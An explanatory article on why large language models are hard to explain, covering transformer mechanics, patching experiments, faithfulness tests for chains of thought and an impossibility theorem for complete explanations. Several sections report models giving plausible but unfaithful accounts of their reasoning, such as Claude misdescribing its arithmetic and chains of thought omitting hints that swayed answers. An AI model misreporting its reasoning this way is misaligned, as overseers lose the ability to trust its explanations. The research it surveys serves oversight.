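# Why large language models are hard to explain and why their behaviour can defy human logic

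## What it takes to explain a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use LLMs to write replies by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text, and repeating until the reply is complete. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An automatic process called training sets these numbers, so the people who build a model can inspect any of them and may still be unable to tell a user why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers in two overlapping fields work on this problem. Explainable AI covers all ways of explaining an AI system's outputs, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer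 the network itself.

### From a prompt to the next word

Almost all current language models use the transformer, a design from 2017, and one short prompt can show how it works. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran the words "The Colosseum is in the city of" through Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The model predicted "Rome" as the next word.

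The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens and the whole prompt into ten. The software then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2, a small older model, the list is 768 numbers long (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Larger models use longer lists.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every token position. Researchers call the running total at one position the residual stream. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes while processing a particular text.

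A layer has two kinds of working part. Attention heads move information between positions. From the vector at each position, a head computes three smaller vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares the query there with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In the notation that Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, use for their survey, adapted here to a single position:

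$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)$$

Here $d_q$ is the number of entries in the query vector, and the softmax function produces the weights. Because $j$ never exceeds $i$, the word "of" at the end of the prompt can draw on "Colosseum", but no word can draw on the words after it.

The other part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and is made up of neurons. Roughly, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and contributes the result to what the layer adds back to the vector. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers for Llama-3.1-70B, each with 64 attention heads and 28,672 neurons, for a total of 5,120 heads and about 2.3 million neurons.

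After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software rescales the scores into probabilities. It then either takes the most probable token or samples one, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Sampling is one reason the same question can get different answers. To get the next token, the software appends the chosen one to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a chat window hides this process by presenting the reply as a single finished block.

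### What training fixes, and what nobody writes

Engineers choose the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the training data, but not the parameters, which start out as random numbers. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, the model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, a separate algorithm nudges the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. After this first stage, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so a second stage, post-training, adjusted the parameters further using sample replies and human preferences.

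Somewhere in its parameters, a trained language model has a procedure for getting from "Colosseum" to "Rome". No programmer wrote this procedure, and no manual describes it. A model can predict the next word well using a procedure that people cannot understand.

Anybody can download an open model's parameters, run the prompt and record every activation. In a sense, the full list of multiplications and additions that produce "Rome" is already a perfect explanation, but it is too long for a person to work through. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) bases its derivations on a standard rule of thumb that counts two operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 140 billion operations per token, not counting the comparisons between positions that attention also needs.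 A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 4,400 years for a single token.

At the end, that person would have the word "Rome" but still not know why the model produced it. Nothing in the arithmetic marks which steps concerned the Colosseum and which concerned English grammar. To learn what the model would have answered about the Louvre, they would have to start again. Quanta Magazine uses a comparison to neuroscience to make much the same point, that a complete map of the connections and a recording from every unit are still of little use for predicting the response to a new prompt.

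The operation count does not always rise with the size of the model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters that activates only 49 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the same rule to such models but counts only active parameters. That gives about 98 billion operations per token for DeepSeek's model, fewer than Llama needs. The lower count does not necessarily make the model easier to explain, because a full account would also have to cover which experts handled each token and why.

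### Three kinds of explanation

Someone who asks why the model answered "Rome" could be asking which words in the prompt mattered. The crudest way to find out is to delete or replace words and watch the output. Atakishiyev and colleagues give a general form for such local explanations. Call the model $f$ and the prompt $x$. The task is to find a simple function $g$ that imitates $f$ on inputs close to $x$, by minimising

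$$\mathcal{L}(f, g; \mathcal{N}_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the model in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_x$ of the prompt. The second penalises complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. In practice $g$ may be just a list of weighted words. The formula is useful because it shows the trade-off explicitly, with a larger $\lambda$ giving a simpler explanation but a worse imitation. Even a very good $g$ would show only that "Colosseum" mattered, not how the model got from that word to a city.

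That requires identifying the internal components that produced the output. These usually form a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Single neurons were poor building blocks because most of them respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers therefore used features, which are internal patterns that represent a property of the text. They found that features for Texas were active as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed these and switched on features for California, the model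 answered "Sacramento". This is close to what most people would accept as an explanation, because it identifies an intermediate step and shows that changing the step changes the answer.

The easiest way to get an explanation of a model's answer is to ask the model. It will produce a fluent explanation, but it generates that text in new runs of the network, after the run that settled the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) treats the decision pass and the explanation pass as separate objects of study. The later pass can still use information from the earlier one, because attention gives it access to the states at earlier positions. Whether the explanation draws on whatever caused the answer has to be tested empirically, because the wording alone cannot show it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly and then describes the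 schoolbook method of carrying the one, but the researchers' tools had detected a different method inside the network. Claude's description was plausible but not faithful, meaning that it did not correctly describe what caused the output.

### Ablation and patching

To find out which components contributed to an output, researchers have to intervene by changing an activation and observing the effect. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes an activation, typically by setting it to zero. Suppose a researcher zeroes the activation at the last token of "Colosseum" and the model no longer answers "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that a model's activations on such a prompt carry several pieces of information at once, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the statement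 is about a location. Losing any of these could spoil the answer, so the ablation doesn't show which one was lost.

Patching is more selective, because it replaces the activation with one from a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues ran "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saved the activation at layer 20 for the token "Tower". They then reran the Colosseum prompt and, at layer 20, replaced the activation at the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved one. They changed nothing else, and the model now answered "Paris".

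The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the activation must have carried information about the landmark, and later layers must have used it. Using a different pair of prompts would test something else. In Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language, and patching from "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the part that determines which attribute of the landmark the model recalls.

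One successful patch shows only that the activation was sufficient, at that layer and position and for that pair of prompts, to bring about "Paris". It may not be the only place that holds the information, so researchers normally sweep across many layers, positions and prompt pairs. The activation may also not be necessary. For example, if either of two attention heads can supply the answer alone, disabling one leaves the answer intact, so a test of necessity finds neither head. A test of sufficiency finds both, because in a run where both carry the wrong information, repairing either one restores the answer. The results reverse if a component needs input from both heads at once, so a researcher who runs only one of these tests can miss part of the circuit.

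### Chain of thought and reasoning models

So far we have considered how to explain a single token. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which write out a long intermediate text, the chain of thought, before the final answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, an automatic scorer rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* describes models with adjustable reasoning effort and reports that the smaller of its two models gets results comparable to the larger one's on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. The extra text evidently contributes to the results. Each of its tokens becomes input to later runs of the network, so a chain of thought can help cause the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. This makes it better evidence than such an explanation, but it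 is not a complete record, because nobody has explained the pass through the network that produces each token.

### Three senses of "cannot be explained"

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The failures could have different causes, and people who call language models unexplainable often do not say which they mean.

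A language model may have no short explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a model which performs well in a sufficiently complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short enough for people to read. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) contains a related proof that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest program that computes the same thing. Better tools cannot get around these results. But the results concern explanations of everything a model does. They do not rule out a short, true explanation of why it said "Rome" on one occasion, and Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

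A short account may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a handful of Llama's 5,120 attention heads deal with landmarks. The 5,120 heads have about $10^{1541}$ possible subsets, which is too many to try. A clever method might skip most of them, but according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), which relies on earlier work by Adolfi and colleagues, finding a minimal circuit is intractable in general. Researchers therefore use approximations, and the circuit they find can depend heavily on the performance measure and cut-off they chose. Many do not aim for the smallest circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, typically claim only that a set of components is sufficient. In particular cases, a better approximation could still find a short account, unless one has been proved not to exist.

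Finally, researchers may find an account that people cannot follow. Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits its tools uncover, even for prompts of only tens of words, whereas the chains of thought of modern models run to thousands. Whether people can follow an account also depends on who is reading it. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues taught thirteen philosophy graduate students to read a model's intermediate states as words. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in prompts of their own. One participant with a computer science background reported, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The researchers took this as a correction of earlier overconfidence, since the same participants were making competent observations.

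## What makes an explanation faithful, and how this is tested

An explanation that people can follow may still be false, as Claude's description of carrying the one was. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

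*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) applies the distinction to self-explanations, a model's own statements of why it gave an answer, and argues that training favours plausibility. Models are trained to imitate human writing and to produce answers that human raters prefer. Both favour explanations that sound right, and neither kind of training tests whether an explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

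Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences and the judge has no reason to suspect it.

An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would look silly and make them doubt the wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with what the model relied on. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people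 reach their goals, as a third quality alongside the other two.

### Explanations as causal claims

"The process by which the model reached its output" is still vague, since no readable explanation covers all of the network's arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation more precisely, as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation. A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model whose variables and interventions correspond to those of the full network.

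Suppose a network adds three numbers, and somebody proposes that it adds the first two, stores the subtotal, and then adds the third. This explanation may leave out millions of multiplications, but it is still a correct abstraction if some part of the network's activations corresponds to the subtotal, so that changing that part has the same effect on the answer as changing the subtotal would have in the proposed calculation.

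Barez and colleagues break the standard into four requirements and apply them to chains of thought. Their running example is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model's chain uses Pythagoras' theorem to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, then adds the sides to get 30 cm.

*Causal relevance* means that the stated steps affect the model's answer. If a researcher replaces a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.

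*Causal dependence* means that the stated reasoning produces the answer. Suppose the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies the total without mentioning the source. The steps about Pythagoras may be correct, but they did not produce the answer of 32.

An explanation is *complete* if it discloses every factor that was critical to the answer. It does not have to match the internal computation step for step. In the triangle example, a chain of thought can leave out how the network squares 12, but it must mention the planted line that determined the total.

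*Soundness* means that the reasoning meets the proper standards for its subject, such as logic or law. Barez and colleagues apply this requirement less strictly, because a model may reason badly. If a model reached its answer through a mistake in addition, a faithful explanation has to include the mistake rather than give a correct derivation. They value soundness mainly because people sometimes want a model whose decision process is a useful guide. That seems to be something people want from the model more than from the explanation. They also call all four requirements jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with applying soundness less strictly. The definition works better if it relies mainly on the first three.

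An explanation can meet some requirements and fail others. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses 13 without comment to calculate the correct perimeter. Something outside the text must have fixed the error. They say the explanation fails on relevance, completeness and soundness, but not necessarily on dependence, because the faulty step may still have helped the model reach the answer.

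### Tests that change the input

The simplest tests suit explanations that highlight words. If the highlighted words mattered, erasing them should make the model less confident. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turn this idea into two scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

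$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the highlighted words. Despite the names, a faithful selection should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) spells out. Take the review "The movie was boring but visually ok", with "boring" highlighted. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full sentence, 0.35 without "boring", and 0.86 on "boring" alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.04, so the highlight looks faithful.

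Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others. If the review had said "boring and tedious", erasing either word alone might barely change the model's confidence, even though the model relied on both. Erasing words also leaves fragments unlike normal text, so confidence may drop partly because the fragments are odd.

When explanations are written in sentences, researchers can test them by inserting words into the input. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, describe a test by Atanasova and colleagues in which a helper model looks for insertions that change the answer. In their illustration, a model judges whether "3! = 2x3" follows from "3! = 1x2x3". It first answers yes, but changes its answer when the second statement becomes "3! = one times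 2x3". If its new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the test marks that explanation as unfaithful. This can be unfair, because the insertion may have shifted the model's focus to another part of the input, which the explanation may correctly describe. A simple search for the inserted words also misses explanations that paraphrase them.

Planted hints work in a similar way, but with a cue that the researcher chooses. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure. The model answers a multiple-choice question $x$. The researcher picks one of the other options at random, call it $L_h$, adds a hint $h$ such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by that option, and runs the model again to get a new chain of thought $c_h$ and answer $\hat{y}_h$. Only cases where the model switches to the hinted option count,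 and for these

$$F_{\text{hint}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_h \text{ mentions } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This test is useful because the researcher knows one real cause of the answer, having inserted it, but the test covers only that cause. A chain that mentions the professor could be wrong about everything else, and the mention itself could have played no part in producing the answer. Deciding what counts as a mention is also difficult. The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used as a judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, largely because most chains didn't mention the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

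### Tests that change the reasoning or the network

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can also tamper with the chain and see whether the answer moves. Parcalabescu and Frank list four versions by Lanham and colleagues:

- cut the chain short and ask for the answer early
- insert a mistake and let the model continue from there
- replace the chain with dots
- reword the beginning without changing its meaning

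If the chain is faithful, the answer should change in all of these except the last, where it should stay the same. Parcalabescu and Frank object that this assumes the model needs the chain. On an easy question, the model may get the right answer either way, so an unchanged answer is little evidence of whether the chain was accurate. A changed answer shows that the text influenced the answer, but misleading text can do that too.

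Another test, by Tutek and colleagues, changes the model's parameters to make it forget the content of one reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes when it responds without a chain of thought. This examines the model's computation more directly, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that it covers only knowledge the chain states. It also works poorly for arithmetic, because making a model forget a number or an operator may disrupt unrelated calculations.

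The most direct test of a causal abstraction is the interchange intervention, which is patching with a prediction worked out in advance. In the addition example, suppose a certain group of activations is thought to hold the subtotal. A researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and saves those activations, which should hold the subtotal 9. They then run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and swap in the saved activations. If the proposal is right, the network should now compute 9 + 3 and answer 12. If it still answers 6, those activations do not carry the subtotal to the output, and if it answers 15, they probably carry the finished total instead. The researcher repeats this over many pairs of inputs, and the share of correct predictions measures how well the abstraction fits. Lindsey and colleagues used much the same logic when they replaced Texas with California and got "Sacramento".

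Interchange interventions require access to a model's activations, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. They also test only the variables that researchers propose. A swap can put the network in a state that no real prompt would produce. Several different abstractions may pass the same test. Before a written explanation can be tested this way, somebody must translate it into variables and places in the network.

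Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show why finding information in the activations is not enough to establish faithfulness. They count a reasoning step as faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding contributes to the output. They gave an open reasoning model 200 computer-security problems and trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect whether its chain of thought contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own chain, and classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes could have been detecting the wording of the chain.

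So Li and colleagues neutralised the direction in the activations that their probe used to detect the vulnerability step, and the model changed its verdict on 15 of 59 problems. Neutralising random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The probe's direction had more effect than the random ones, though the difference was borderline (p = 0.051). Without the random controls, the 15 changes would have made its effect look much larger than it was.

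### Predicting what the model will do

A good explanation should also help people predict what the model will do, and simulatability measures how well it does so. In the basic version, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to Doshi-Velez and Kim, people predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, without seeing the model. The task is harder when people study explanations of some answers and then predict the model's answers to new questions, because the explanations can no longer reveal the answers directly.

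Suppose an observer correctly predicts 60 of 100 new answers without the explanations and 74 with them. The raw improvement is 14 percentage points, but the observer had only 40 points left to gain. The normalised gain is the share of that gap the explanations closed:

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.35$$

An observer who improved from 90 to 93.5 correct predictions per 100 would have the same normalised gain. The measure therefore allows comparisons between easy and hard cases, but it becomes unstable as the unaided score approaches 100. Small samples also make the estimated improvement imprecise. If the two scores in the earlier example came from separate sets of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 1 to 27 points.

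An explanation that scores well on this test does carry information about the model's behaviour, unlike the imaginary punctuation highlights, but it may still be wrong about the cause. Someone who believed a model favours long answers could predict its choices well even if it actually favours detailed ones, as long as long answers are usually detailed. Only a question with a long, vague option would reveal the mistake. Zaman and Srivastava add that a chain of thought can contain enough for an observer to reproduce the model's answer and still leave out a hint that influenced it.

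### How far the tests agree

If all these tests measured the same thing, they should give similar verdicts on the same explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. These are the shares of explanations that two of the models got past each test on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
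|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 65% | 58% |
| Planted hints | 1% | 100% |
| Cutting the chain short | 53% | 0% |
| Replacing the chain with dots | 57% | 0% |
| Adding a mistake | 58% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 100% |

Some of the spread is expected because counterfactual edits test explanations written after the answer, while the other tests apply to chains of thought. But for Llama 2, scores on the chain-of-thought tests alone range from 1% to 58%. We can learn little about GPT-2's explanations from its scores. It is a weak model whose answers mostly stay the same when its input changes, so it passes every test that requires a stable answer and fails every test that requires the answer to change.

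Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They consider this necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes whose outputs happen to agree. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. They acknowledge that it also measures self-consistency. Their objection is weaker against unlearning and interchange interventions, which change the network itself.

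Zaman and Srivastava argue more narrowly that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness because they count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when any short text must leave out some of what influenced the answer. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed another test. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the unlearning test passes a chain if even one of its steps matters.

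They also sampled 128 chains per question. If $n$ of these led to the hinted answer and $c$ of the $n$ mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. With the professor hint, one small model came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while two others stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a piece of metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra samples barely helped the small models. So some omissions do seem to come from compression. But a user normally sees one chain, not sixteen, and may well get one that leaves the hint out.

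Their most interesting evidence splits the hint's effect in two. Let $p_h(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and chain $c$, and let $x_h$ be the question with the hint. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

The direct effect is the change in the model's answer when the hint is added but the original chain is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed but the chain the model wrote after seeing it is kept. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models, even for chains that never mentioned the professor. These chains therefore influenced the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen.

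However, a chain can carry a hint's influence without disclosing it. If the hint leads the model to write a one-sided argument for option B, the argument will push the answer towards B, but a reader still won't know why the model argued for B. The result therefore supports the claim that the chain affects the answer, but leaves open whether the chain is a complete explanation. The disagreement with Barez and colleagues is mostly about how complete an explanation must be. By their standard, a hint that changed the answer is a critical factor, so leaving it out is a failure. They cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning and reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Their stricter standard seems right for someone checking whether an improper influence decided a case.

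In FaithMATE, Sun and colleagues trained three open models to write chains of thought that scored higher on one faithfulness test, then checked whether scores on the other tests rose too. Among the four tests that tamper with the chain, training on one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Chance alone would give about 36. The gains were small, averaging roughly 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

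Improving a model's score on one faithfulness test can lower its score on another. When Sun and colleagues trained models to respond to inserted mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. They suggest that paraphrasing rewards stable answers, while the other three tests reward answers that change. Training on the unlearning test improved the other scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. The tests clearly overlap, but a better score on one is not enough to call a model more faithful in general.

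*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two faithfulness measures to pick explanations to include in prompts as worked examples. The measures disagreed substantially, so the choice of measure affected which explanations were picked and how much they improved the model's answers.

### The missing answer key

These disagreements would be easy to settle if researchers knew the true reasons behind a model's answers. For an ordinary program, they could consult the source code, but nobody wrote down the procedure a language model follows. Asking people to judge explanations does not help either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also advise against scoring explanations by whether they support the correct answer, since a model's mistakes need explaining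 as much as its successes.

Researchers can read a network's activations, but they cannot check an explanation directly against them. To check a sentence such as "I applied Pythagoras' theorem", a researcher first has to say which activations would count as applying the theorem. That is another claim about the model that needs testing.

Researchers can partly check a test of faithfulness by creating the cause of a model's answer themselves. Planting a hint does this for one factor. Sun and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark in which Zaman and Srivastava edited models to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning chains, then checked whether each test ranked the faithful one higher. A test that fails on such cases is suspect, but one that passes may still fail on an ordinary model, where nobody planted the reasons and they may be much messier. Sun and colleagues therefore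 treat all their measures as proxies and do not claim to have validated any.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any simplification fails on some inputs, so finding one such failure proves little. They suggest assessing how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and range of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. Li and colleagues similarly propose that researchers state in their publications exactly which property they are claiming and mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed.

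## Mathematical limits on complete explanations

If faithfulness comes in degrees, a completely faithful explanation would get everything about a model's behaviour right. Suzuki and Wang consider this kind of explanation in their impossibility result. The result has four conditions, which are a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness.

### The four-way impossibility theorem

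Suzuki and Wang had to replace each condition with something they could measure. For the environment they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The string "01" repeated a million times has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. For a typical string of two million random binary digits, no program much shorter than the string can print it. The theorem uses the conditional version, $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs the reply $y$ when it receives the prompt $x$. If the right reply is always the prompt spelled backwards, $C(y \mid x)$ stays small however long the prompt is.

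The measure of performance here is log loss, $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, where $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the reply $y$ for the input $x$. A model that gives the right reply a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

A completely faithful explanation $e_x$ is a text from which a fixed program can calculate, to any desired precision, the model's probability for every possible reply to $x$. This is a demanding standard for behaviour, but unlike the causal standard of Barez and colleagues, it does not require the text to describe how the network computes those probabilities.

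Interpretability is the hardest of the four to define, so Suzuki and Wang avoid defining it. They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and show that it can't be. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X| + 2\log_2(L|e_X| + 1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big] + c$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the prompts and correct replies in the environment, $|e_X|$ is the number of characters in the explanation, and $L$ is the largest number of bits needed to encode a character (7 for ASCII, the basic English character set). The constant $c$ does not depend on the model or the environment. The expected log loss, the encoded length of the explanation and a small logarithmic term must add up to at least the expected complexity of the replies, up to a constant.

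The proof is an argument about compression. Suppose Alice wants to send the reply $y$ to Bob, who already has the prompt $x$. She sends the explanation $e_x$, followed by a code for $y$. Bob uses the explanation to calculate the model's probabilities, and a standard technique called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding turns these into a codebook in which likely replies have short codes. The code for $y$ needs at most $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + 4$ bits. Bob looks it up and recovers the reply. Alice's message and Bob's decoding software therefore form a program that produces $y$ from $x$, so their combined length is at least $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation stops and the code starts, and the constant accounts for Bob's software.

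Suppose the replies have an expected complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's expected log loss is 100 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation and the logarithmic term must account for the other 900 bits. The logarithmic term is about 20 bits, so the explanation for one prompt needs about 880 bits, or some 126 ASCII characters.

### How much the theorem shows

Suppose that the environment is a fair coin and the reply is a record of 1,000 flips. Nearly all such records have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one record in a thousand has a program shorter than 990 bits. The best possible model gives every record a probability of $2^{-1000}$, so its log loss is also 1,000 bits. The two quantities cancel, so the theorem imposes no constraint. This is the right result, because "every sequence is equally likely" is a short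 and completely faithful explanation of that model.

The theorem sets a meaningful limit only when the replies are complex and the model still predicts them well, so complex outputs alone don't make a model hard to explain. To predict such replies, the model must have information that isn't in the prompt, and a completely faithful explanation must contain that information too. Suzuki and Wang prove that the gap between complexity and unpredictability can be arbitrarily large, using an environment with one fixed reply that no short program can produce. A model that recites this reply perfectly has zero log loss, but any faithful explanation of the model must include the whole reply in some form.

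For a single prompt, the bound is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. A program can produce the reply $y$ by containing a copy of it, so $C(y \mid x)$ can never be much larger than the length of $y$. The theorem therefore never requires the explanation for one prompt to be much longer than a reply to it. The 126 characters in the example would fill only a couple of lines, though they might be unintelligible.

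The theorem has stronger implications if we treat a long list of questions as one prompt and the list of answers as one reply. Suppose a model answers a million unrelated factual questions, each answer contains 10 bits of information that its question does not supply, and the model loses 1 bit on each. A single explanation covering the whole list then needs about 9 million bits, or 1.3 million characters. At the reading speed Suzuki and Wang use, 238 words a minute, that would take about 20 hours to read. The assumptions about the model are invented, but they show why a model that knows a lot needs a long explanation.

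Length is an imperfect measure of how hard an explanation is to understand. A model that has memorised a million facts could be explained by a table of those facts, and readers could simply look up the entry they needed. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation might be easy to follow if it is regular, and reply that a regular text would have a short equivalent, which the theorem rules out. But an encyclopedia is easy to understand without being regular. People worry about models that use a procedure nobody can follow, and the theorem does not distinguish these from models that have memorised many simple things.

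The constant $c$ also depends on what the reader already knows, because Bob's software includes the program that interprets explanations, and that program may already contain a great deal of information. To a reader who knows the Gettysburg Address by heart, "it recites the Gettysburg Address" is a complete explanation of a model that does only that. Representing such a reader mathematically takes a long interpretation program, which makes $c$ very negative and weakens the bound by about as much as the reader already knows. An explanation has to be long only if the model contains a lot of information that the reader lacks.

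Nobody can put actual values into the inequality. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating the complexity term for a realistic environment. If a short program could write as well as a modern language model, their result would not matter for language. They hypothesise that no such program exists, and support this by pointing out that computers generated poor text until large language models arrived. This historical evidence is reasonable, but it is not part of the proof.

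The model's code and parameters are a completely faithful explanation of it, but they are far too long to read. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading without a break gets through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, a small model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take 14 years to read. The length of the shortest complete explanation lies between the theorem's minimum and the length of the code and parameters, but the theorem does not determine where.

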